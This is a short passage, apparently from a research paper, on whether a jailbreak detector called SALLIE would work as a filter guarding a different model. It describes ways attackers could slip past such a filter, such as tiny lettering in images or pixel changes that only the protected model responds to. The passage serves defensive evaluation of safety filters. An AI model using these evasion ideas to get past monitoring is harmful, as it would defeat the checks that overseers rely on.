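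SALLIE's results give some indication of how well such a filter would detect attacks. The tests label an input harmful based on the collection it comes from, whether or not the attack works on the backbone. The same inputs would therefore get the same scores if the backbone were filtering them for another model.

But an attacker would design new inputs for the protected model, and the filter might process them differently. An image might contain small lettering that the protected model can read and the filter can't, or pixel changes that affect only one of the two. To learn how often this happens, researchers would have to collect attacks that succeed on the protected model and measure how many the filter catches.
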